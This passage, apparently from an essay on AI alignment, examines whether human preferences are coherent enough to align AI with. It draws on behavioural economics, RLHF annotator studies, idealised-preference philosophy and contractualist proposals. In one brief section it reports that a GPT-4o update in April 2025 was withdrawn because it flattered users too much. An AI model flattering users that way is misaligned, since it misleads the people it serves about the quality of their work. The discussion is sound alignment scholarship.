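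He would have to know which part of the algorithm represented her chance of winning. Variables in a computer program may have helpful names, but neurons don't, and neuroscientists still disagree about what neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex represent.

### Choices that economists can trust

Welfare economists face a similar problem when they want a policy to make someone better off but that person's choices conflict. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that uses only the choices that don't conflict. Under this rule, option A is better for a person than option B if she never chooses B when A is available, however the options are presented.

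Suppose the dieter eats in a cafeteria. She never takes crisps when there is fruit, wherever the staff put them. But when she chooses between cake and fruit, she takes whichever is at the front of the counter. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, fruit is better for her than crisps, but cake and fruit are unranked.

The resulting ranking can't contain a cycle. If A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, she could not choose anything from a menu of all three, because each option would be worse than another. The rule also requires no theory of what goes on in her mind. But the more her choices vary, the fewer options it can rank, and it gives the least guidance on the decisions where she most needs help.

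Bernheim and Rangel therefore let economists discard choices that clearly rest on a misunderstanding. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car coming from the right. They wrongly believe the road is clear, so their choice isn't evidence that they want to be hit. The cafeteria case is harder because moving the cake to the front doesn't mislead the dieter about what it is.

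Many behavioural economists go further and try to work out what a person would choose if she made no errors. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this "preference purification". They objected that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. Psychologists have not found such an agent. A dieter who wants a cake more because it looks more tempting at the front of the counter makes no error of reasoning, so correcting her reasoning may not produce a fixed ranking of cake and fruit.

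This objection is less convincing for the visitors crossing the road. To correct their mistake, we only need to know that they want to stay alive and are wrong about the traffic. We don't need to assume an inner agent with a complete ranking of everything. The objection is much stronger when an economist or an AI system claims to know how someone would resolve a conflict that she has never resolved herself.

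Economists' tests for mistakes also give inconsistent results. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether the same pattern of choices appears in a related task where it is clearly wrong. In experiments on risky choices, the methods identified different decisions as open to improvement and led to conflicting conclusions about people's legitimate attitudes to risk.

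Confidence is a particularly ambiguous sign of whether someone has made a mistake. Enke and Graeber point out in *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* that people may doubt whether they have made the best decision either because they are unsure how to combine the relevant facts or because they are unsure what they want. Help with combining the facts would remove only the first kind of doubt.

### Risk preferences in tasks without risk

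*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) reports the clearest attempt to expose mistakes by looking for them in a related task. The experiment examines two well-known findings about gambles. First, people tend to pay more than the expected value for a small chance of a gain and less than the expected value for a large chance, with the reverse pattern for losses. Second, they show loss aversion. Economists often interpret both findings as preferences about risk, and both are central to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles.

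Oprea asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, ten boxes contained $25 and the rest were empty. Under the lottery rule, a participant received the contents of one random box, so she had a 10% chance of $25. Under the other rule, which Oprea calls a mirror, she received the average of all the boxes, or $2.50 for certain. Preferences about risk can't affect the value of a mirror, so anyone who valued this one at $5 made a mistake.

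Oprea tested 673 people in all, 184 of them in the main version. They overvalued and undervalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries, and showed apparent loss aversion even in mirrors that could not produce a loss. People who showed these patterns more strongly with lotteries also tended to show them more strongly with mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of what economists call risk preference consists of mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to value. If so, an AI system that learned to buy someone long shots because she overpays for them would be copying her mistake.

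*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the data and attributes the original result to a confusing experiment. It found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on questions testing whether they understood the rules. Among the other 25%, the typical participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

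On the research blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of participants valued a worse prospect above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. He also shows how confusion could produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will answer $12.50 on average, which is too much for a 10% chance of $25 and too little for a 90% chance.

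Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the original result still holds among the participants who made no errors if one uses the mean instead of the median, which he considers a poor summary of these data. But a few careless people can change a mean considerably. If 80% of participants value the $2.50 mirror correctly and the other 20% answer at random, with an average of $12.50, the median is still $2.50, but the mean rises to 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50.

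The dispute is partly about whether such answers are measurement errors or the mistakes that Oprea wanted to study. In either case, they aren't preferences, and all sides agree that earlier researchers paid too little attention to them. How common they were in earlier experiments remains uncertain. George Wu, one of Oprea's critics, later asked people to make simple choices between two options, where random answers would not produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. People treated lotteries and mirrors very differently. Oprea's experiment therefore shows that confusion can look like an attitude to risk, but it is weak evidence that confusion explains most of the attitudes to risk that people appear to have.

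### What annotators believe about the AI

False or uncertain beliefs can also affect the comparisons that developers use in RLHF. Suppose an annotator watches two videos of a self-driving car, one where it takes a short road along a cliff and one where it takes a longer road inland. She values a safe trip on the cliff road at 10 points, the inland trip at 5, and driving off the cliff at −100. If she thinks the car has a 1% chance of falling, the cliff road is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 points, so she prefers it. If she thinks the chance is 10%, the cliff road is worth −1, so she prefers the inland road, even though she values each outcome the same as before.

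Standard reward learning assumes that annotators judge only what they see in a clip, or that they expect the agent to behave perfectly afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) proposes a model in which annotators judge an action by what they expect the agent to be able to do. To test this, the researchers showed some people a video of a car driving well, others a video of a car drifting across lanes and crashing, and the rest no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

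The researchers excluded participants who failed attention checks and analysed 46 people in each group, using only answers people were extremely confident in. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The difference was small, and neither group differed reliably from the people who had seen no video. According to a language model analysis of participants' comments, the crash video lowered their opinions of the car's abilities. But the video may also have made accidents more vivid and caution more attractive, so the experiment doesn't prove that beliefs about the car caused the whole effect.

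Dandekar and colleagues simulated how such beliefs affect training. Their agent crossed a grid with dangerous cliffs and sometimes moved at random. When it moved at random half of the time, it earned −7.4 points after training on labels that accounted for this and −8.5 after training on labels based on perfect control. But accurate beliefs did not always help. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it earned 3.1 points with labels based on perfect control and 1.5 with labels that accounted for the random moves.

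They recommend showing annotators typical examples of what the current system does, including its failures. A developer who showed only the successes would be manipulating the annotators' preferences. Even accurate examples go out of date as the system improves, so a reward model trained on last year's labels may still penalise taking the cliff road after the car has become safe enough to use it.

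### Who writes the prompts

Preference data can also mislead because of who provides them. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) compare preference data with a medical trial. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, and the annotator's choice is the outcome. To know what other people would choose if they saw the same answers, a researcher needs to assume that there are no confounders, which are factors that affect both which prompts and answers people see and how they choose.

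Users who write their own prompts often violate this assumption. Suppose doctors write 80% of the questions about drug interactions and choose the more technical answer 90% of the time, while patients write the rest and choose it 20% of the time. The technical answer will win 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the comparisons. A reward model will learn that technical answers are better for these questions. But if the same questions went to random users, of whom 10% were doctors, the technical answer would win 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27% of the time. Expertise is a confounder, because it influences both what users ask and which answers they like.

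A developer can remove this bias by assigning prompts at random, or by recording who is a doctor and estimating the two groups' preferences separately. Random assignment alone still produces an average of the two groups' preferences, which may suit neither. Correlated features of the answers cause another problem. If every answer about work is formal and every answer about hobbies is casual, the developer can't tell from the data whether people like formality in general or only in answers about work. The developer would need people to compare formal and casual answers on the same subject.

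These methods can show what annotators would choose in circumstances that the data don't cover, but they can't by themselves show why. Even in a perfectly randomised study, a patient might reject the technical answer because she prefers plain language or because she wrongly thinks it contradicts her doctor. To find out which, the developer could correct her belief and ask her to choose again.

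## Whether reflection makes preferences coherent

A patient who rejects an answer because she misunderstands it may choose differently once someone corrects her. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that, more generally, an AI system should aim at what people would prefer if they were better informed and had thought things through, rather than at what they prefer now. If reflection made those preferences coherent, a utility function could represent them, even though it can't represent people's present ones.

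### What a better-informed person would want

Philosophers have defined idealised preferences in several ways. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), asks what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. In his example, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, which will make him feel worse, but his informed self would want him to drink clear fluids. Railton treats the informed self as an adviser because its needs differ from those of the actual self, as when a woman who would have no use for a library if she knew everything might still, as her own adviser, want her actual self to visit one.

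David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), holds that something is a value if people would want to want it after imagining it as fully as possible. This test can give a different result from Brandt's. A smoker who vividly understands the risks might still crave cigarettes but wish she didn't. Her craving would then pass Brandt's test but fail Lewis's.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the general form of such views. They hold that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. On these views, her idealised attitudes make the thing valuable, so nobody can check the process against an independent right answer.

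### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, proposed idealising the preferences of all humanity. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A very advanced AI would work out humanity's volition roughly as follows:

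1. It models each person, perhaps from a complete record of their brain state.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further in each other's company.
3. It leaves out desires that they would not want it to count. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people. His volition doesn't include the murder.
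4. It estimates how far to trust each prediction. A prediction is less trustworthy if it could easily have come out differently ("spread"), if the person would contradict himself ("muddle"), or if his present self would struggle to understand the result ("distance").
5. It acts where many people's volitions strongly agree and few strongly conflict. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%.

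The procedure could also rewrite itself if people's volition favoured a different one.

"Coherent" here means agreement between people rather than completeness and transitivity. In a message the following month, Yudkowsky wrote that humans don't run on expected utility at all. His plan also allows for reflection failing to settle what people want. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop them from destroying it. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to predict, the AI should consult a programmer or shut down safely.

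### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who argued with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, proposes much less extrapolation. He looks for preferences in the mental models that people use to compare situations, and would combine them in five steps:

1. Collect partial preferences, which compare situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each has a weight that reflects its strength.
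2. Sort them into preferences about the world, about what kind of person to be, and about which preferences to have.
3. Extend them to situations the person has never considered, and put them on a common scale.
4. Use the preferences about preferences to raise or lower the weights of the others, then add everything up.
5. Check whether the resulting utility function would lead to disaster.

People have few preferences in mind at any moment, so the AI would have to estimate how someone would react to a short question or event. For example, it might predict whether that person would grant human rights to a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong describes this as the first tentative step of Yudkowsky's extrapolation. He keeps the questions short to avoid changing the person's values.

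Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences. For an even simpler example, suppose the smoker's desire for cigarettes has a weight of 5 and her desire for health a weight of 4, but she would rather not crave cigarettes. Her desire for health becomes the stronger of the two if this wish halves the weight of the craving to 2.5, but not if it reduces the weight by only a tenth, to 4.5.

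The procedure produces a coherent ranking in both cases, because totals can always be ordered. This coherence comes from the arithmetic, so it is not evidence that the smoker had a coherent ranking beforehand. Armstrong accepts this and regards the utility function as something the AI constructs rather than discovers.

### From error to a single ranking

A more ambitious argument holds that people would arrive at coherent preferences by themselves if they reflected well enough:

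1. Inconsistency in a person's present preferences is an error.
2. Reflection removes errors.
3. Therefore, reflection would leave her with one coherent ranking.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She pays to swap tickets, notices that she is losing money, and settles on New York, then San Francisco, then Los Angeles. But reversing any one of her three preferences would have removed the cycle:

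| Preference she reverses | Her new ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |

Her losses give her a reason to change something, but not to choose one of these rankings over the others. The argument therefore also needs the premise that only one correction is right for her.

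The first premise also doesn't cover gaps in preferences. A woman who can't rank two jobs has not contradicted herself, so she may find no error to correct when she reflects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that human values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all. If so, forcing her preferences into a complete ranking would misrepresent what she cares about.

### Whether people regard inconsistency as a mistake

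The statistician Leonard Savage made the inconsistent choices in Allais's problem, but changed his mind after redescribing each lottery as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In the version with prizes of $2,400 and $2,500, this makes it easy to see that the options in each pair differ only on the first 34 tickets, where both pairs offer the same choice. Savage wrote in 1954 that by reversing his preference he had "corrected an error".

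In 1974, Slovic and Tversky let people reconsider their choices after reading arguments for the independence axiom, and many who had violated it kept their original choices.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people regard violations of rules such as transitivity as mistakes by their own standards. They first asked 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, which of several rules they wanted their choices to follow. A participant who selected transitivity agreed to have the rule applied to her choices. If she chose lottery A over B and B over C, and the researchers used that rule to determine her payment, she would get A rather than C. If she hadn't selected the rule, she would choose between A and C herself.

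Nielsen and Rehbeck found that, on average, about 85% of participants selected each of six standard axioms. To check that participants weren't just agreeing to any rule, the researchers also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Only about 10% selected these.

Participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Of those who had selected transitivity, 43% violated it. Overall, participants who had selected an axiom violated it about as often as those who had not.

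Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between a rule and their choices, and let them change either, both or neither. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. Those who changed their choices probably considered them mistakes. Those who left the conflict in place may have wanted to make an exception to the rule, or may have found no change they could accept.

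In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball used a similar method with hypothetical retirement investments. They showed 596 Cornell students where their choices were inconsistent and let them reconsider. The students' new choices were on average more consistent with almost all the axioms.

These experiments support the first premise for many people and many choices. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) identifies only a handful of experiments on the question since 2010, and notes that they involve some form of "education" or "preaching". These methods may influence the answers. In a shorter online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who did worse on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. These people may have made more mistakes that they were glad to correct, or they may have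 been more willing to defer to a rule on a screen.

### A student defends his reversal

An interview from Lichtenstein and Slovic's research shows why someone might leave an inconsistency in place. The student had considered two bets:

- Bet A: an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150.
- Bet B: a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1/36 chance of losing 100.

One participant chose bet B over bet A three times, but in his latest bids he valued A at 550 points and B at 400. When Lichtenstein asked if this bothered him, he said it showed that his reasoning "isn't so good", but that he had no qualms. She then took him through a money pump. He would pay 550 points for A, swap it for B, and sell B back for 401, losing 149 points. He saw the problem at once and agreed that he might change something.

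But he found no change he could accept. He couldn't raise his bid for B, because B could pay at most 400. He could have made his answers consistent by lowering his bid for A to 399 or less, but he thought A was worth more than that, so he said doing this would only make him "look rational". He also couldn't honestly say that he would be happier playing A.

He explained his bid of 550 for A by saying that he had about a one-third chance of winning and that 550 was about a third of the prize. This leaves out the likely loss of 150 points, a possible mistake that Lichtenstein did not raise. The bet's average payoff is 11/36 × 1,600 − 25/36 × 150, or about 385 points. If he meant to bid the average payoff, correcting his arithmetic would have put his bid for A below 400 and removed the reversal. Learning about this specific mistake might therefore have helped him more than learning that his answers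 were inconsistent, but not if he valued A at 550 for some other reason.

### How the route can change the result

Even successful reflection may lead to different preferences depending on how someone reflects. Carlsmith imagines a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Before reading it, she would regard this as brainwashing, but afterwards she would think she had discovered something important. What she ends up valuing depends on whether her ideal process of reflection includes the book, and may also depend on the order in which she reads it and other books.

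Giving a person all the relevant information might not resolve the conflicts between her desires, because there may be no fact about the world that determines which desire should take priority. A version of her who knew everything would also be very unlike her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny machines for reasons he can't explain to the original Carlsmith. If the original would prefer a world of happy puppies, it is not obvious that he should defer to the enhanced version.

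A developer could instead let each person choose how to reflect. But people have conflicting preferences about this too. Fred's hatred and his wish to be free of it are both desires, and Yudkowsky's procedure favours the wish. Carlsmith asks why a desire should have more authority just because it is about another desire. A person might also choose a bad method, such as one that locks in her beliefs before she learns much.

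Asking which method she would choose after reflection is circular, because the answer depends on how she reflects. Her approval of the method afterwards is too weak a test, since Bob also approved of his conversion to conspiracy theories.

Carlsmith also doubts that an idealised self has authority over the actual one. A friend worried that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self. What the friend would want under certain conditions is a fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. On this view, idealised selves are possible advisers, and a person can listen to some more than others.

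### Aiming at what most routes agree on

Defenders of idealisation can hope that different ways of reflecting eventually reach the same conclusions. Carlsmith allows that this is possible, but nobody has shown that it happens. He also considers the more modest reply that reflection can be useful even if its results are partly indeterminate. His possible selves might disagree about many things, but hardly any of them would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks, so he can conclude that doing either would be a mistake for him.

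In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky proposes combining the possible "reflective equilibria" of the whole human species and choosing what has the most coherent support among them. A reflective equilibrium is a state in which people's principles and particular judgements fit together.

But the preferences that most routes agree on may not form a coherent ranking. Suppose Francene is equally likely to end up with each of the three rankings in the table. Following the majority then produces a cycle, as it did with the professor's three meeting places, and it is the same cycle Francene started with.

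Requiring all the routes to agree avoids this problem but leaves the three cities unranked. If every route ranked a week in an airport below all three cities, an AI system could still rule out the airport. This approach suits Yudkowsky, who is more cautious about causing things than about preventing them. It identifies some outcomes to avoid but doesn't produce the complete ranking that the original argument was meant to provide.

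Another approach is to reflect in small steps. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests beginning with obvious improvements, such as removing urgent dangers that leave people no time to think, then letting each improved version of a person choose the next step. Carlsmith considers this a reasonable process to defer to. Approval before each step is harder to fake than approval afterwards, though many acceptable steps could still lead to an outcome the person would have rejected at the start. The commenter acknowledges that even the early steps involve value judgements, because they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

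### Finding a preference or making one

If the student had lowered his bid after correcting his arithmetic, reflection would have helped him find what the bet was worth to him. If he had lowered it only because Lichtenstein kept pressing him, he would have produced a new answer without uncovering an old one. In general, a person discovers a preference through reflection if what she already cares about settles the result, and creates one if the result depends on how she happens to reflect. When a reader asked Armstrong whether his hypothetical questions reveal preferences or force people to choose, he answered "a bit of both". He expects some answers to change with the wording and timing of the question, but not at random.

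Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment shows that many people made their choices consistent when they reconsidered them, but not whether they would have settled on the same choices if they had reconsidered them differently. The experiments in which markets removed preference reversals leave the same question open.

A better test would vary the order in which people reconsider their preferences. Suppose researchers found 200 people with Francene's cycle and gave them all the same information and arguments. A random half would first reconsider their choice between New York and San Francisco, and the rest their choice between San Francisco and Los Angeles. If people tended to reverse whichever preference they reconsidered first, the first group would mostly end up ranking San Francisco highest, and the second Los Angeles. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, this difference would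 show that the order of reflection had helped shape their final preferences.

Similar results in both groups would be harder to interpret. People might have found rankings they already had, or one persuasive argument might have led them all to the same ranking whatever they wanted before. To tell these apart, the researchers could first measure how much each person cared about food, weather and cost, and use this to predict her final ranking. If her own priorities predicted her ranking better than other people's priorities did, the ranking would depend at least partly on what she cared about before the experiment.

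Even perfect predictions of how someone would rank her options after reflection would not settle whether she had that preference all along, because that depends on whether a preference is a disposition or a judgement. An AI system could act on the predicted ranking in either case. But if the order in which she considers the issues changes the ranking, a system that guides her reflection will partly determine what she ends up wanting.

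## What an AI system could be aligned with

An AI system usually has to act before its user has reflected on what she wants. Suppose a writer asks an assistant for frank criticism of her first novel. It gives her two reviews, one frank and one flattering, and she rates the flattering one higher. Her request and her rating conflict, so the assistant needs some way to decide how to review her next draft.

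OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update flattered users too much. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

The writer's rating has several possible explanations. She may want criticism but have enjoyed the praise, or she may have believed the praise. She may have asked for frankness only because serious writers are supposed to. The frank review may also have been badly argued.

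Researchers have proposed aligning AI with people's preferences (using better models of them), with the values behind those preferences, with standards for the AI's role, or with a good process for forming preferences. Whichever target is used, it should not depend on how someone asks about it, and it should cover the choices the system has to make, last long enough to act on, and be separable from context, false beliefs and mistakes.

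### Preferences, with better models

One reason to keep preferences as the target is that they leave the writer in charge. She is entitled to want praise, and a developer who overrides her rating may be wrong about what she values. Developers can also measure preferences and check their predictions against what she chooses next.

Preferences may be coherent enough for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work where people readily trade their values against each other, as they do when buying groceries or planning a trip. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

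For harder cases, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes in *Human Compatible* (2019) building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what these are and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off.

Suppose the assistant is considering whether to rewrite a chapter. It estimates a 70% chance that this would be worth 10 to the writer and a 30% chance that it would be worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the assistant asks first and she always judges correctly, it rewrites the chapter only when she will benefit, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. But if she judges wrongly with probability e, asking is worth

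7 × (1 − e) − 3 × e = 7 − 10e

Asking is therefore better than going ahead only if she is wrong less than 30% of the time. Russell's argument requires people's answers to be informative enough to make asking worthwhile, but it doesn't require people to be perfectly consistent.

An uncertain assistant can also treat the writer's request and her rating as two pieces of evidence. Suppose it starts with even odds that she wants criticism or praise. It assumes that 90% of people who want criticism ask for it, as do 30% of those who want praise. It also assumes that 40% of people who want criticism rate flattery higher anyway, compared with 90% of those who want praise. The probability that she wants criticism is then

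(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 57%

If the assistant assumes that only 10% of people who want criticism rate flattery higher, the probability falls to 25%. Her behaviour is the same in both calculations, and the results differ because of the assumption about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this assumption can't be inferred from her behaviour alone.

Uncertainty is also a poor way to represent a missing preference. The writer may never have decided how much discomfort a better novel is worth. An assistant that is 57% confident she wants criticism would then be estimating a preference she doesn't have, and asking her might create one.

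Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who is judging or which criterion they have in mind. They showed that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that rewards options for beating many others. In response, they developed reward models that give each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of one number.

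Suppose half of the annotators would score a flattering review 10 and the rest would score it 0, while everyone would score a bland review 5. Both reviews average 5, but a distributional model can tell them apart. A developer could then have the assistant avoid answers that some people would hate, or ask the user when the scores are widely spread. When the researchers judged answers by the low end of their score distributions, the reward model was less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to defeat safety training. But the spread doesn't show why the scores differ, because annotators who firmly disagree can produce the same distribution as annotators who keep changing their minds.

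Ghafouri and colleagues would therefore check the annotations before training on them. They recommend discarding non-attitudes, improving questions where people construct a preference on the spot, and correcting confusing instructions. Someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time may still have a weak preference worth learning.

These checks can miss differences in how people understand the question. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply her own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models. Filtering would not resolve the writer's case either, because if she always asks for frankness and always rates flattery higher, both answers pass the consistency checks.

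### The values behind a preference

The writer's preference for one review over another doesn't show her reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling the reasons too, by dividing a decision into three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as accuracy and kindness. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can in that context, a step called commensuration. Finally, she decides what to do.

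Suppose the writer evaluates the reviews as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Review | Accuracy | Kindness | Total when accuracy has 70% of the weight | Total when kindness has 70% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Flattering | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Accurate and considerate | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

When she asks for a review, she is thinking about her next draft and cares most about accuracy. When she rates the reviews, the criticism has just hurt her and she cares most about kindness. Her ranking of the first two reviews therefore reverses, even though she hasn't changed her mind about how accurate or kind each one is. An assistant that had learned only her overall preferences would have to choose between frankness and flattery, but one that knew why she liked each review could look for a third that she would prefer to both.

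The three-stage model also allows for gaps, because the second stage can leave options unranked. But it is harder to apply than it looks in the table. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that judging whether a review is helpful requires working out what the writer is trying to achieve and whether the review serves that purpose. They think language models may have learned a rough version of concepts like helpfulness from human text.

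The model is meant to describe how people decide, not to serve as a design for AI. It fits the evidence that people's concern for particular features of their options is steadier than their rankings of whole options. However, it doesn't determine how much weight the assistant should give each feature when the writer's own weights change, and the kidney studies suggest that some people's weights change often.

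In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a way to collect values directly and combine them across people. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, because she considers attending to them part of living well. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the preference for quiet expresses a value, because checking that the restaurant is open is purely practical.

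Their procedure works as follows:

1. Participants consider a question that a user might ask a chatbot, such as how to handle disobedient children.
2. A language model interviews each of them about what matters in that situation, including choices they have made themselves and what they paid attention to.
3. The model writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what to attend to.
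4. Participants compare two cards and say which value is wiser in a given context.
5. These judgements form a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each value to those that people consider wiser in the same context.

By their definition, one value is wiser than another if a person who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else. For example, participants might consider "give criticism the writer can use" wiser than "say exactly what you think", because it keeps the honesty and adds concern for what the honesty is meant to achieve.

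The cards are much more specific than words such as "honesty". One of the researchers' examples of honesty involves choosing precise words and inviting the other person's view, and another involves speaking from the heart even when it feels risky. Two people who both value honesty could therefore want quite different reviews.

Klingefjord and colleagues tested the procedure on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions, including one about abortion. They report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and that 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these people as experts in advance.

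These results are good evidence that people found the process acceptable, but weaker evidence that it measured values they already had, because a participant may feel well represented by an attractive description that a language model wrote for her. The researchers also left training a model on the graph for later work.

A moral graph can have gaps, because people may consider neither of two values wiser. It can also contain cycles, because pooling people's judgements about which values are wiser can produce them, just as pooling their preferences can.

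### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than to satisfy its user's preferences. They argue that RLHF already trains models to do something like this, since annotators' judgements are evidence about standards such as truthfulness.

They suggest that a good assistant would admit when it isn't sure what a person wants, and wouldn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It would respect the values behind a request, which can take priority over the person's immediate preferences. It would also leave the person free to change those values, and would respect other people's interests.

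By these standards, the assistant should give the writer an honest review. It could use her rating to improve its tone, and ask whether she now wants encouragement instead. The standards don't change each time she rates a review, and they don't need to rank every possible review. They can rule out false praise and let her preferences decide between the honest reviews. But the assistant has to know which role it is playing, because an editor should point out that the plot doesn't work, while a friend at a launch party probably shouldn't.

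The assistant's actions also affect other people. If the writer asked it to post fake, enthusiastic reader reviews on a bookshop's website, it could satisfy her preferences only by deceiving customers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate its standards. This idea comes from contractualism, a family of theories that base moral or political rules on what people could agree to.

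Agreeing on standards has practical advantages over adding up everyone's preferences. People don't need to put all outcomes on one scale, and no developer has to be impartially benevolent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree more easily on a limited set of rules than on how to compare everyone's preferences. People who can't agree can each use their own system if it hardly affects others. Disagreement is more dangerous when one person's system can seriously harm others, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope people would at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

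Real negotiations are slow, though, so an assistant can't hold one before each answer. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an assistant should approximate what people would agree to, spending more effort when the stakes are high or the situation is unusual. It might consult people, simulate a negotiation between them, or follow a rule that reflects earlier agreements. For example, a town may ban noise after 10 p.m. because most residents want to sleep. If everyone affected by a New Year's Eve party is at the party and has agreed to the noise, an assistant that understood the rule's purpose could recognise an exception.

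Levine and colleagues suggest measuring the benefit of an agreement x by the Nash product, which multiplies each person's gain compared with having no agreement:

benefit of x = Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

Suppose ending the party at ten gains the host 2 and her neighbour 4, while ending it at one in the morning gains them 5 and 3. The products are 8 and 15, so the later time ranks higher. If the host's gains were measured on a scale that halved her numbers, the products would be 4 and 7.5, and the later time would still rank higher. The formula can therefore rank agreements without assuming that a point means the same to both people.

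This advantage disappears when the assistant decides how much effort to spend. Levine and colleagues propose choosing the method with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the effort it takes. Suppose that following the ten o'clock rule takes no effort, while simulating a negotiation, which would reveal the better agreement, takes 6 units. On the original scale, the simulation is worth 15 − 6 = 9, more than the rule's 8. On the other scale, it is worth 7.5 − 6 = 1.5, less than the rule's 4. The arbitrary choice of scale would then determine whether the assistant runs the simulation. They present this formula as only one way to formalise their idea, and another might avoid the problem.

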